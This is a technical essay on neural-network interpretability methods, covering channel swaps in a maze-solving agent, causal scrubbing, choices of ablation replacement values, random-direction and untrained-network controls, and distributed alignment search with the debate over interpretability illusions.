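Mini and colleagues injected the values of the eleven channels from a donor maze into a run on a recipient maze, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged. In the main experiment they looked at decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze than in the recipient, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

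The same-place swap replaces everything in the channels except the cheese's position. Its 11 per cent effect must come from other information in those channels, such as the layout of the walls, or from the mismatch between channels from two different mazes. The different-place swap also changes the cheese's position, and this accounts for the other 29 percentage points.

A second experiment added a control with eleven channels drawn at random from the rest. It measured the average change in move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

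| Channels swapped | Donor has the cheese in the same place | Donor has the cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| eleven random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These numbers are small partly because the mazes have no loops. Moving the cheese therefore changes the first step towards it only from squares on the path between its old and new positions. The first step is the same from every other square, and including those squares lowers the average.

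Keeping the cheese position the same made the swap about 30 per cent less disruptive in the cheese-tracking channels, but made no such difference in the random channels. Mazes that share a cheese position might also be alike in other ways, but those similarities should have made the swap less disruptive in the random channels too.

The 0.88 per cent fits the hypothesis less well. The hypothesis predicts a value near zero, but this one is larger than either result for the random channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have selected channels with an unusually strong influence on the moves. Their control can't test this explanation because it matches the number of channels but not the size of the change. Their written procedure also draws new donor mazes for each channel.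 If they followed it literally, the eleven channels in the cheese-anywhere condition could mark eleven different cheese positions, and the 1.26 per cent would include the effect of that contradiction.

The decision-square result is still good evidence that, at a fork, these channels mainly contribute the cheese's position. They also carry other information, though perhaps not much, and the cheese also affects the agent by other routes. Mini and colleagues measured how readily the agent would go to a given square, using the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the way. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave 0.647 and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695, but putting real cheese on the square gave a higher value than either.

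The paper describes the channels as representing a goal. A simpler interpretation is that they hold the cheese's location and later layers determine whether the agent goes there. When the swapped-in position was far from the top-right corner, the agent tended to ignore it, just as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* later examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where high values in channel 121 push the agent upwards. When the cheese is in the top-right region, as in training, moving up nearly always leads towards the cheese when the channel is high. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often directs the agent to the top-right corner instead. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the agent's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent. This explains more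 specifically than the 2023 paper why the agent misses the cheese.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later interpreted channels in a recurrent network that plans its moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A high value at a square in a channel means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. They also worked out how the filters between channels extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. The maze study identified what some channels track, but did not explain how the network computes or uses that information.

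### Causal scrubbing

Mini and colleagues took the logic of their test from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a method for checking explanations of a network, developed by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. If part of a network depends on only one feature of the input, then replacing that part's value with its value from another input with the same feature should not change the network's behaviour.

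The method needs a precise hypothesis with three parts: a graph of the network's computations, a simpler graph that is supposed to explain the network, and a map from each node in the simpler graph to a node in the first.

1. Pick a reference input at random and start at the network's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the output and appears in the explanation, draw a new input that agrees with the reference input on that part's supposed feature.
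3. For all the parts that the explanation leaves out, take the values from one unrelated input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the parts further back, with each new input as the reference for its own branch, until every branch reaches the input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork, average the loss over many reference inputs, and compare it with the loss of the intact network.

Suppose the inputs are triples of numbers. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, part D combines their results with "or", and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may take the values of A and D from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both inputs, which also makes the "or" true for both. B's value can't come from that run, because 0 doesn't exceed 3. C's value can come from a run on any input.

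A more detailed explanation allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. On their scale, 100 per cent is the intact network's loss and 0 per cent is the loss with shuffled labels. The claim that three attention heads pass the important information to the output scored 93 per cent. When they added claims about how those heads compute that information, the score fell to 72 per cent.

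They also tested a common account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. This account recovered only 35 per cent, while a version with several extra pathways recovered 86 per cent.

The maze experiment tests a single claim about what the eleven channels depend on, not how earlier layers compute the cheese's position or what later layers do with it.

A hypothesis can pass the full test and still be wrong. Causal scrubbing checks only that certain swaps are harmless, so it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If Mini and colleagues had used only mazes with the cheese in the far corner square, "position of the cheese" and "position of the corner" would have permitted the same swaps.

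The method also needs other inputs that share the feature exactly. These are easy to find with computer-generated mazes but often impossible to find with text. Redwood Research gives the example of a first name at three particular positions in a passage and a surname at three others, a combination that probably occurs once on the web. Continuous features cause a similar problem, because the basic method doesn't allow swaps between inputs whose values only nearly match.

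Randomisation can also make errors cancel. Suppose two parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1 to the output, and the two errors are always equal, so the squared error is always 4. If a hypothesis omits this correlation, the test draws the two parts from different inputs, and the errors cancel half the time. The average squared error falls to 2, so the scrubbed network does better because the hypothesis is incomplete. Circuits that suppress a rule of thumb can have the same effect. They only hurt performance on inputs where the rule works, so randising them there can offset the error caused by real gaps in the hypothesis.

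Few researchers adopted the full procedure. In a later review, one of the method's authors said this was probably because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, which the author attributed to the explanations being unimpressive. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on very small models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one of the procedure's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than a test that replaces activations with their means, and uses that test instead.

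### What each replacement value removes and adds

Any test that removes part of a network must replace that part's original values with something. Redwood Research argues for using values from other inputs, because the usual claim is that the part carries no *relevant information* about the current input. The network may still depend on the part's values staying in their normal range, and replacing them with zero or a mean can disturb that.

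Two toy networks show how much can depend on this choice. Each has one hidden unit, whose activation $a$ takes two values equally often. In the first network, $a$ is 9 or 11 and the output is $a - 10$. In the second, $a$ is −1 or 1 and the output is $a^2$, which is always 1. The last two columns give the mean squared difference from the intact network's output.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it can add | First network | Second network |
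|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | all information, and the unit's usual level | a level the unit never has | 101 | 1 |
| mean | all information about the input | an average the unit never has | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread | all information about the input | random values, some of them unusual | 2 | 2 |
| value from another input | the link to this input | information about the wrong input | 2 | 0 |
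| best constant | all information about the input | as little as possible | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, any replacement value that ignores the input gives an error of at least 1. Losing the information therefore accounts for 1 point of error, and the other 100 points that appear when the unit is set to zero arise because zero is an unusual value for it. In the second network, losing the information adds no error, yet replacing the unit's value with zero, its mean or noise makes the unit look important.

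Real networks have units like these. According to the follow-up on the maze network, channel 7 of the last convolutional layer ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero makes little sense. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks controlling simulated robot arms used their memory. They held the memory at its average over normal runs instead of setting it to zero, because a network that doesn't use the information in its memory may still have learned to rely on a constant offset from it, which zeroing would remove.

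Dai and colleagues held the memory constant throughout the run. For a Fetch robot without joint sensors, this lowered the success rate only from 1.000 to 0.988 when the agent had been trained with ordinary visuals, but from 0.983 to 0.658 when it had been trained with random colours and textures. Agents trained with random colours and textures evidently needed a memory that changes. Holding the memory constant also prevented the network from refilling it, which Li and Liu's agent may have done.

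A neuron's mean value can also be one it rarely takes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) show a neuron whose values cluster around two separate peaks. They propose using the most common value instead of the mean.

Gaussian noise comes in two forms. The table replaces the value with noise, which removes the original completely. Other experimenters *add* noise to the original, and then the result depends on how much they add. In the first toy network, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an error of 0.01, and a standard deviation of 10 gives an error of 100. Weak noise leaves most of the information in place, while strong noise mostly adds disturbance. (One can likewise move a value only part of the way towards any replacement, which makes full ablation one end of a scale.)

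The last row of the table is optimal ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the replacement for a component $A$ as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact network's output on input $X$, $M_A(X, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Because $a$ is the same for every input, it contains no information about any particular input. In practice they start with $a$ at the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

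They divide the damage from any replacement into deletion, the loss of information that the network used, and spoofing, the harm from false or incoherent information. The best constant, $a^*$, minimises spoofing. No replacement drawn independently of the input can do less damage on average, because its average damage is taken over the constants it might draw, and none of them does less damage than $a^*$.

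Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as setting the component to zero, 33.0 per cent as much as setting it to its mean, and 17.7 per cent as much as using values from other inputs. By their argument, the rest of the damage is all spoofing, so for a typical component the usual methods mostly measured the effect of the replacement.

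They also tried a more careful swap, in which the donor sentence differed only in the names. For the median component, the optimal figure was 88.9 per cent of the damage this swap caused. This is a good reason to choose closely matched donors where they exist.

Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that harms performance least, so the result is best read as a lower bound on how much the component matters. For example, if most inputs in a task have the same answer, the best constant may supply that answer. Even with a well-chosen constant, the network's overall state may be one it would never normally produce.

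### How often the choice changes the conclusion

Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 51 per cent when they set each neuron to its most common value, 50 per cent when they used its mean and 48 per cent when they used zero. It fell to between 18 and 27 per cent when they used values from other inputs.

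The donor inputs were random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so the replacement values carried a lot of information about an unrelated input. A matched donor avoids this kind of damage. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the replacement that Redwood Research recommends than it appears.

Comparisons from 2026 mostly concern circuits, small sets of components that are supposed to perform a task while everything else is ablated. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the kind of input used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the ablated activations were replaced with values from other inputs, but in no model when they were replaced with means, and it disappeared when they were replaced with zeros. The paper attributes the advantage to the replacement values rather than to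 real specialisation.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) used replacement values from altered prompts to find circuits that complete documentation for computer code. With means as the replacement values instead, circuits in two models scored zero, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. A circuit found with one type of replacement may therefore fail completely with another, and it's hard to predict which circuits will.

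The problem affects keep and remove tests differently. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that keeping one set of attention heads and zeroing the rest preserved a Llama model's performance well, but removing that set did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. It suggests that the heads may be redundant, or that zeroing the others may also have removed some interference. In the second case, the high score in the keep test would be partly due to the ablation itself.

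Some conclusions depend less on the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they were to be backups for other heads, and scored each ranking on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking based on ablating one head at a time scored from 0.603 with zeros as the replacement to 0.753 with means. A ranking that also accounted for which other heads were ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements tested. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also measures how much its results depend on the replacement, without assuming that one choice is correct.

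The different-place swap removes the cheese's true position and inserts a false one, so its 40 per cent measures how easily a false position redirects the agent, not how much the agent needs these channels to find the real cheese. An early account by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), reports that zeroing channel 55 alone weakened cheese-seeking reliably but only subtly.

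A closer test of whether the eleven channels are necessary would replace their values with those from the same maze without the cheese. Mini and colleagues did something similar. They recorded how the cheese changed the activations at the start of a maze, then subtracted that difference at every later step. Across 100 mazes, this made moves towards the cheese much less likely. However, the subtraction covered all 128 channels, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the eleven.

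## Comparing one direction with random directions in a recurrent world model

Removing the units that best predict a network's answer can have little effect on that answer. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this in four image classifiers. They sorted the units of each layer into sixteen equal groups by their overall activity and by how much more they responded to one class of image, such as bookcases, than to others. They trained a probe on each group, then set its units to zero and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking.

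Probes did best on groups that responded much more, or much less, to the class than to other images, but removing most of these groups did little harm. Removing units that were both selective and highly active did the most harm. In one layer of AlexNet, it lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases. However, setting a highly active unit to zero changes its value more, and the groups matched only in their number of units, so some of the difference may come from the size of the change.

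Comparison with random changes of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues' maze experiment lacked this control, but *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) included it for a single direction.

### A direction that tracks surprise

Aadithiyan trained a small version of the world model DreamerV3 on simulated control tasks. In the main task, a cart has to swing a pole upright. The network's memory is a GRU, like the maze agent's, with 256 hidden units. At each step the network predicts a compressed summary of the next observation, and computes the actual summary once the observation arrives. It can also continue from its own predictions without observations, which researchers call imagination.

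The gap between the predicted and actual summaries measures the network's surprise. Aadithiyan calculated this gap as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden state whether the surprise was above its median. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction $v$.

The probe's score depends on more than the current step. Aadithiyan compared it with a count of recent high-surprise steps that gives each step 5 per cent less weight than the one after it:

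$$C_t = \sum_i 0.95^i\, \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{KL}_{t-i} > \text{median}].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the surprise $i$ steps ago was above the median and 0 otherwise. This count explained 80 per cent of the variation in the score, while the current surprise alone explained 52 per cent. Aadithiyan therefore calls $v$ a confusion direction, using "confusion" to mean surprise that has lasted several steps.

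Confusion also correlated with how far the model's predictions drifted from what happened (0.39) and with how much the model overestimated future rewards (0.48). The direction might contribute to these errors or only reflect the conditions in which they occur.

### The edits and the null distribution

To find out, Aadithiyan edited 600 hidden states that the probe had not seen in training. The main edit was

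$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which sets the state's value along $v$ to zero. The network then ran for $k$ more steps from both $h$ and $h'$, and the difference in the probe's score gave the effect of the edit. On average, the edit immediately lowered the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.586.

Zero may be an unusual value along $v$, so Aadithiyan also injected real values. Each edit replaced only the recipient state's value along $v$, using the value from a donor state with the opposite level of confusion but otherwise similar values. The score fell by 0.761, so an unusual value is unlikely to explain the first result.

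To judge the size of these effects, one needs to know what the same edit does along an arbitrary direction. Aadithiyan repeated the removal along 50 random directions. Their effects form a null distribution, the range of results to expect if the chosen direction is nothing special. The chosen direction's percentile is the share of random directions with a less extreme effect. Its z-score is

$$z = \frac{\text{effect of chosen direction} - \text{mean of random effects}}{\text{standard deviation of random effects}}.$$

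The random directions' effects on the probe's score had a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.026, so the fall of 0.586 has a z-score of about −22.

| Outcome | Confusion direction | z-score against random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's score, immediately | falls by 0.586 | −22 |
| Probe's score after 1, 5 and 10 steps | 81%, 60% and 50% of the immediate effect remains | −19, −15 and −13 |
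| Routing decision | changes in 82% of cases, against 25% for random directions | +26 |
| Drift of imagination from reality | no clear difference | between −1 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of the next observation | no clear difference | between −1 and 1 |

The routing decision is a choice between requesting a real observation and letting the model continue in imagination.

Large z-scores can suggest more certainty than 50 draws provide. If $B$ is the number of random directions and $m$ of them do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is $(1+m)/(B+1)$. If the chosen direction beats all 50, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. A z-score of −22 would imply a far smaller probability only if the null distribution stayed normal far into its tails, which 50 draws can't establish. Using 600 states makes each direction's average more precise but doesn't add random directions.

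### Which behaviour does the direction drive?

Geometry nearly guarantees the immediate effect on the probe's score. The score depends on a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, and $v$ points along $w$. Removing the state's component along any unit vector $u$ changes this sum by $-(h \cdot u)(w \cdot u)$. If $u = v$, the second factor equals the full length of $w$. If $u$ is a random direction in 256 dimensions, the factor is typically $1/\sqrt{256}$, or one-sixteenth, of that length. An edit along $v$ therefore moves the sum about 16 times as far as a random edit of the same size, so a large z-score was to be expected even if the network makes no use of $v$. The exact z-score also depends on how the probe converts the sum into a score.

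The later measurements are more informative because the network has updated its state in between. The effect shrinks by 19 per cent in the first step and by about 5 per cent a step on average after that, close to the rate in the count $C_t$. So the network does carry the value along $v$ forward. But it could do that without using the value for anything else. Suppose one hidden number follows the rule

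$$c_{t+1} = 0.95\,c_t + \text{new surprise},$$

and no other part of the network reads it. Removing $c$ would lower a probe's score, and 60 per cent of the effect would remain after ten steps, but no prediction would change.

The routing result doesn't rule this out either, because the routing decision is the probe's score compared with a threshold. This rule was added to the network, which does not request observations itself. The random directions changed a quarter of the decisions, even though their average effect on the score was close to zero. This can happen because a random edit can raise the score in some states and lower it in others. Without this control, the full 82 per cent of decisions that changed might have seemed specific to the confusion direction.

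The last two outcomes in the table do depend on what the network computes, and the confusion direction affected them no more than a random direction did. Aadithiyan repeated the experiment on five separately trained models. The effect on the probe's score was more extreme than the random effects in all five models, with z-scores from −3.9 to −8.0. The effect on routing was more extreme than the random effects in three models, and the effect on next-step prediction error in none.

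Aadithiyan concludes that the model reads its own confusion from this direction, but that the direction is not the mechanism behind its short-term accuracy. The results support the second claim better than the first, since only the probe is known to read the direction. They show that the direction controls the probe's score, and therefore any system that uses that score, but not that it drives the model's predictions. They also could not show an effect on an agent's choices, because the actions in the recorded data were random. A claim that a direction "drives behaviour" has to name the behaviour and must rest on a measure of it other than the read-out used to find the direction.

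The null result shows only that the confusion direction did not stand out from random directions. It does not rule out a small effect from editing that direction, which could be lost in the spread of effects from the random edits. The two dynamics measures also leave out the imagined rewards, whose errors correlated more strongly with confusion. Editing the direction and comparing the change in predicted rewards with the changes from the same 50 controls would test that connection.

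### Building a fair random control

As with the maze channels, a random control needs to match more than the number of dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control that removed a random subspace from a language model at the same three layers as the chosen one. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but held a much smaller share of the state's squared length, because $k$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional state hold only about $k/d$ of it. The experiment therefore could not distinguish an effect of the chosen directions from the effect of removing more of the state.

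Aadithiyan says that the random directions were matched in scale, but not whether this means the length of the direction or the size of the change to the hidden state. This could matter because the confusion direction is almost perpendicular to the 50 directions in which the hidden state varies most. Only about 0.1 per cent of its squared length lies along them, compared with about 20 per cent for a typical random direction. If Aadithiyan matched only the lengths, the random edits may have changed the state more than the confusion edit did. The effect on the probe would then be more impressive, but the null result for the dynamics would be weaker, because the confusion edit would have been smaller than the random edits used as controls.

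Even two changes of equal length can disturb the output by different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, studied steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to a language model's hidden state. For a small change of size $c$ along a unit vector $v$, the disturbance to the model's next-token probabilities is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

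where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive those probabilities are to changes in the state. Luo and colleagues adjusted $c$ for each direction until it caused about the same disturbance on unrelated prompts. A larger effect on the behaviour of interest then can't come simply from greater disruption in general.

The distribution of the random directions also matters. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniform draw ignores this. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) re-examined a result that had looked like a fault in sparse autoencoders. Replacing a hidden state with the autoencoder's approximation changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction.

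Lee and Heimersheim instead drew two artificial states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real states, and used

$$u = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert}$$

as the random direction. Against these directions, the autoencoder's errors no longer looked abnormally large, though the comparison varied between layers. For a subspace of $K$ dimensions, one can draw $K$ such directions and make them perpendicular. Neuroscientists had already used the same idea. Elsayed and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of their recordings to test whether two patterns of brain activity were unusually close to perpendicular.

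Luo and colleagues show how much the choice of random directions can affect a conclusion. They took a direction meant to reduce the language model Qwen3-14B's tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, and compared its average effect of 4.23 with the effects of three sets of 320 random directions. The first set was drawn uniformly, and the second came from the eight directions of greatest variance. For the third, they rebuilt the steering direction after randomly swapping the two sides of the example pairs used to build it.

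| How they drew the random directions | 95th percentile of the effects | Draws that beat the chosen direction | Spread of cosines with the chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniformly | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| within the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| by swapping example pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The chosen direction passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third, with a p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01. This failure is weak evidence against the direction, because the four random directions that beat it were all similar to it, with cosines above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The uniform directions were easy to beat because they were almost perpendicular to the chosen one.

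The more extreme the percentile claimed, the more random draws are needed. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction, which lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The chosen direction had much larger effects, but one draw cannot show whether 7.8 points is typical of random directions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used 20 draws for each control and treated results beyond the 97.5th percentile as descriptive only, since 20 draws cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws and found them insufficient because, after correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, which is above their threshold of 0.01.

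### Untrained networks as a second control

Comparing one direction with random directions tests whether it stands out within a particular network, but not whether the finding depends on anything the network learned. To test that, one can replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the direction.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose this as a standard test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. The usual analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues compare the result from the trained network with those from many randomised networks, using the p-value formula given earlier, where $B$ is now the number of randomised networks.

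They first trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the hidden states of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model. The randomised layers had learned nothing about sentiment, but they passed on enough information about the words for a probe to use. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies.

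A third experiment, by Méloux and colleagues, gave a more positive result. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. They randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the output of the last random layer still explained 38 per cent. The trained layers did better, ending about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. So the layers had learned something about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

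These experiments concern probes, but researchers can apply the same control to interventions, especially when they find a direction by training on the effect they want to produce. In the confusion study, the control could show which results depend on learning. A probe's score would fall immediately even in an untrained network, because that effect follows from the geometry, but the persistence over ten steps is more likely to be learned. If an untrained unit replaced half its value at each step, about 0.1 per cent of an edit would remain in it after ten steps, whereas Aadithiyan measured a 50 per cent effect.

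## When part of a state has a larger effect than the whole

In several experiments, injecting part of a donor's state changed the output more than injecting all of it, which is unexpected because the whole state contains the part. The experimenters may have separated the relevant dimensions from others that interfere with them, or their search may have found a way to change the output that the network itself never uses. One has to look at how they chose the dimensions to tell which explanation applies.

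### A subspace that recovers most of the whole-state effect

Tang and colleagues studied worked examples in prompts and found the expected order, with the whole state having a larger effect than part of it. They tested Llama-3-8B on 34 relations with 90 questions each. The model answered 66.0 per cent of questions correctly with intact examples, against a baseline of 40.0 per cent. Injecting the whole state closed 98.1 per cent of this gap, injecting the 73 dimensions they had chosen closed 78.8 per cent, and injecting the other 4023 did not help.

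They picked the layer by injecting the whole state at each layer in turn. This had almost no effect up to layer 14, and the effect rose steeply after layer 21. To pick the dimensions, they put the recorded states into a matrix $H$ and the matching targets into a matrix $Y$, and computed

$$C = \tfrac{1}{n} H^\top Y.$$

A singular value decomposition of $C$ ranks directions in the hidden state by how strongly they vary together with the targets. Tang and colleagues kept the top directions that together accounted for 98 per cent of this shared variation. The procedure doesn't use injection results, so it can't favour a direction just because injecting it changes the output a lot.

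The baseline is not entirely clear. Tang and colleagues define it as a prompt with disrupted examples, but later call the same 40.0 per cent a "zero-shot" result, which would mean a prompt with no examples. Disrupted examples might mislead the model in a way that missing ones would not. The comparison between the subspace and its complement holds either way, provided that both used the same recipient.

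A more serious limitation is that the donor and the recipient are asked the same question. By layer 30 the donor's state may already contain the answer, say "Paris", and the 73 dimensions may transfer that answer rather than the relation. The relation-switching experiment seems to have the same problem, because it used states for the same entity. Injecting from a different question about the same relation would test which one the dimensions carry. The model should answer its own question if they carry the relation, and give the donor's answer if they carry the answer.

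A gain of zero from the complement alone also doesn't prove that it contributes nothing. The subspace alone raised accuracy by 20.5 points, but the two together raised it by 25.5. Accuracy rises only when the right answer's score passes all the others. If that score must increase by 3 units, and the subspace adds 2 and the complement 1, neither raises accuracy alone.

### Training a subspace on the effect of injecting it

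Many researchers instead choose dimensions using distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the paper with the two-unit network rotated by 20 degrees. The right rotation for that network was known in advance, whereas DAS learns the rotation by trial and error.

1. Write down an algorithm that the network might follow, including its intermediate variables. For example, to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, an algorithm could compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results.
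2. Choose a recipient input and a donor input. In the algorithm, replace one intermediate variable with its value for the donor, and work out the new answer.
3. Make the matching change in the network: rotate the recipient's state, overwrite a few coordinates with the donor's, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's. Repeat for many pairs of inputs, without changing the network's weights.

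The usual training objective is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the algorithm's answer. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. On the task with two pairs of objects, DAS reached 100 per cent, while a brute-force search over groups of individual units reached 60 per cent. The researcher has to fix the number of coordinates in advance, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

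Even a perfect score does not show what the dimensions represent. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT that seemed to record whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second search split this subspace almost perfectly into parts that identified the words. The network had stored the two words there, and later layers could work out the relation from them.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks. Its score stayed at chance in small networks but rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the input. DAS can therefore find some effects that training did not create if it has enough dimensions to search.

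### A direction that outperforms its layer

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) applied DAS to GPT-2 small on the task of naming a recipient. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". It does this using a circuit of attention heads that tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. The donor prompt has the first two names in the opposite order, so injecting its position information should make the model favour "John".

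The metric is the log odds of the right name over the wrong one, which average about 3.5 in ordinary runs, or odds of about 33 to 1. Cutting the log odds by 100 per cent makes the two names equally likely, and a larger cut makes the wrong name more likely.

They trained one direction in the residual stream and another in the hidden units of the feed-forward layer (MLP), both in layer 8 at the last token. The MLP processes each token separately and adds its result to the residual stream.

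| What they injected | Cut in log odds, MLP units | Cut in log odds, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| trained direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| unread part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, the whole state made the model slightly more confident in the right name, yet one direction out of 3072 nearly halved the log odds. The layer's output matrix turns those 3072 numbers into 768, so at least 2304 dimensions of the hidden units can't affect anything later. Removing the trained direction's component in these unread dimensions destroyed most of its effect, even though that component has no effect by itself. (The residual stream has no dimensions that all later layers ignore. There, "unread" means unread by three attention heads that copy the name.)

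Makelov and colleagues explain this with a network small enough to calculate by hand. It copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first number varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. Their states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Injecting along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds the projection of this difference onto $v$, which is (2, 2, 0), to the recipient's state. The mixed state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same output that the donor's input produces, although the injection left $h_3$ unchanged. The difference in $h_1$, which does not affect the output, changed $h_2$ from 0 to 2, a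 value that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ disconnected, $h_2$ dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

Comparing the direction with its complement doesn't expose the problem. Injecting everything except $v$ gives the state (3, −2, 5), whose output is $-4 + 5 = 1$, the same as without injection. By Tang and colleagues' standard, $v$ therefore looks both sufficient and necessary. $h_3$ gives the same outputs, so it looks sufficient and necessary too. Their null result for the complement can't rule out this kind of illusion, but they chose dimensions without searching for an effect, which makes it less likely.

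The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 also worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so it was not just fitted to the training sentences. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer learned.

### The objection that good explanations fail the same test

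In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, accept the arithmetic but reject the word "illusion". On their reading, a direction is illusory if it loses most of its effect when its unread part is removed. They show that by this test $h_3$, the direction that obviously carries the signal in the copying network, also counts as illusory.

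The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output responds only to movement along that line. The part of $h_3$ along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Injecting only this part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ retains 20 per cent of its effect.

The injection formula assumes a direction of length 1, but the remaining part is shorter, so the size of the loss depends on whether that part is rescaled. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss.

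| Direction | Output after injection | Unread part removed | Unread part removed, remainder rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$, which carries the signal | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $v$, the supposed illusion | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

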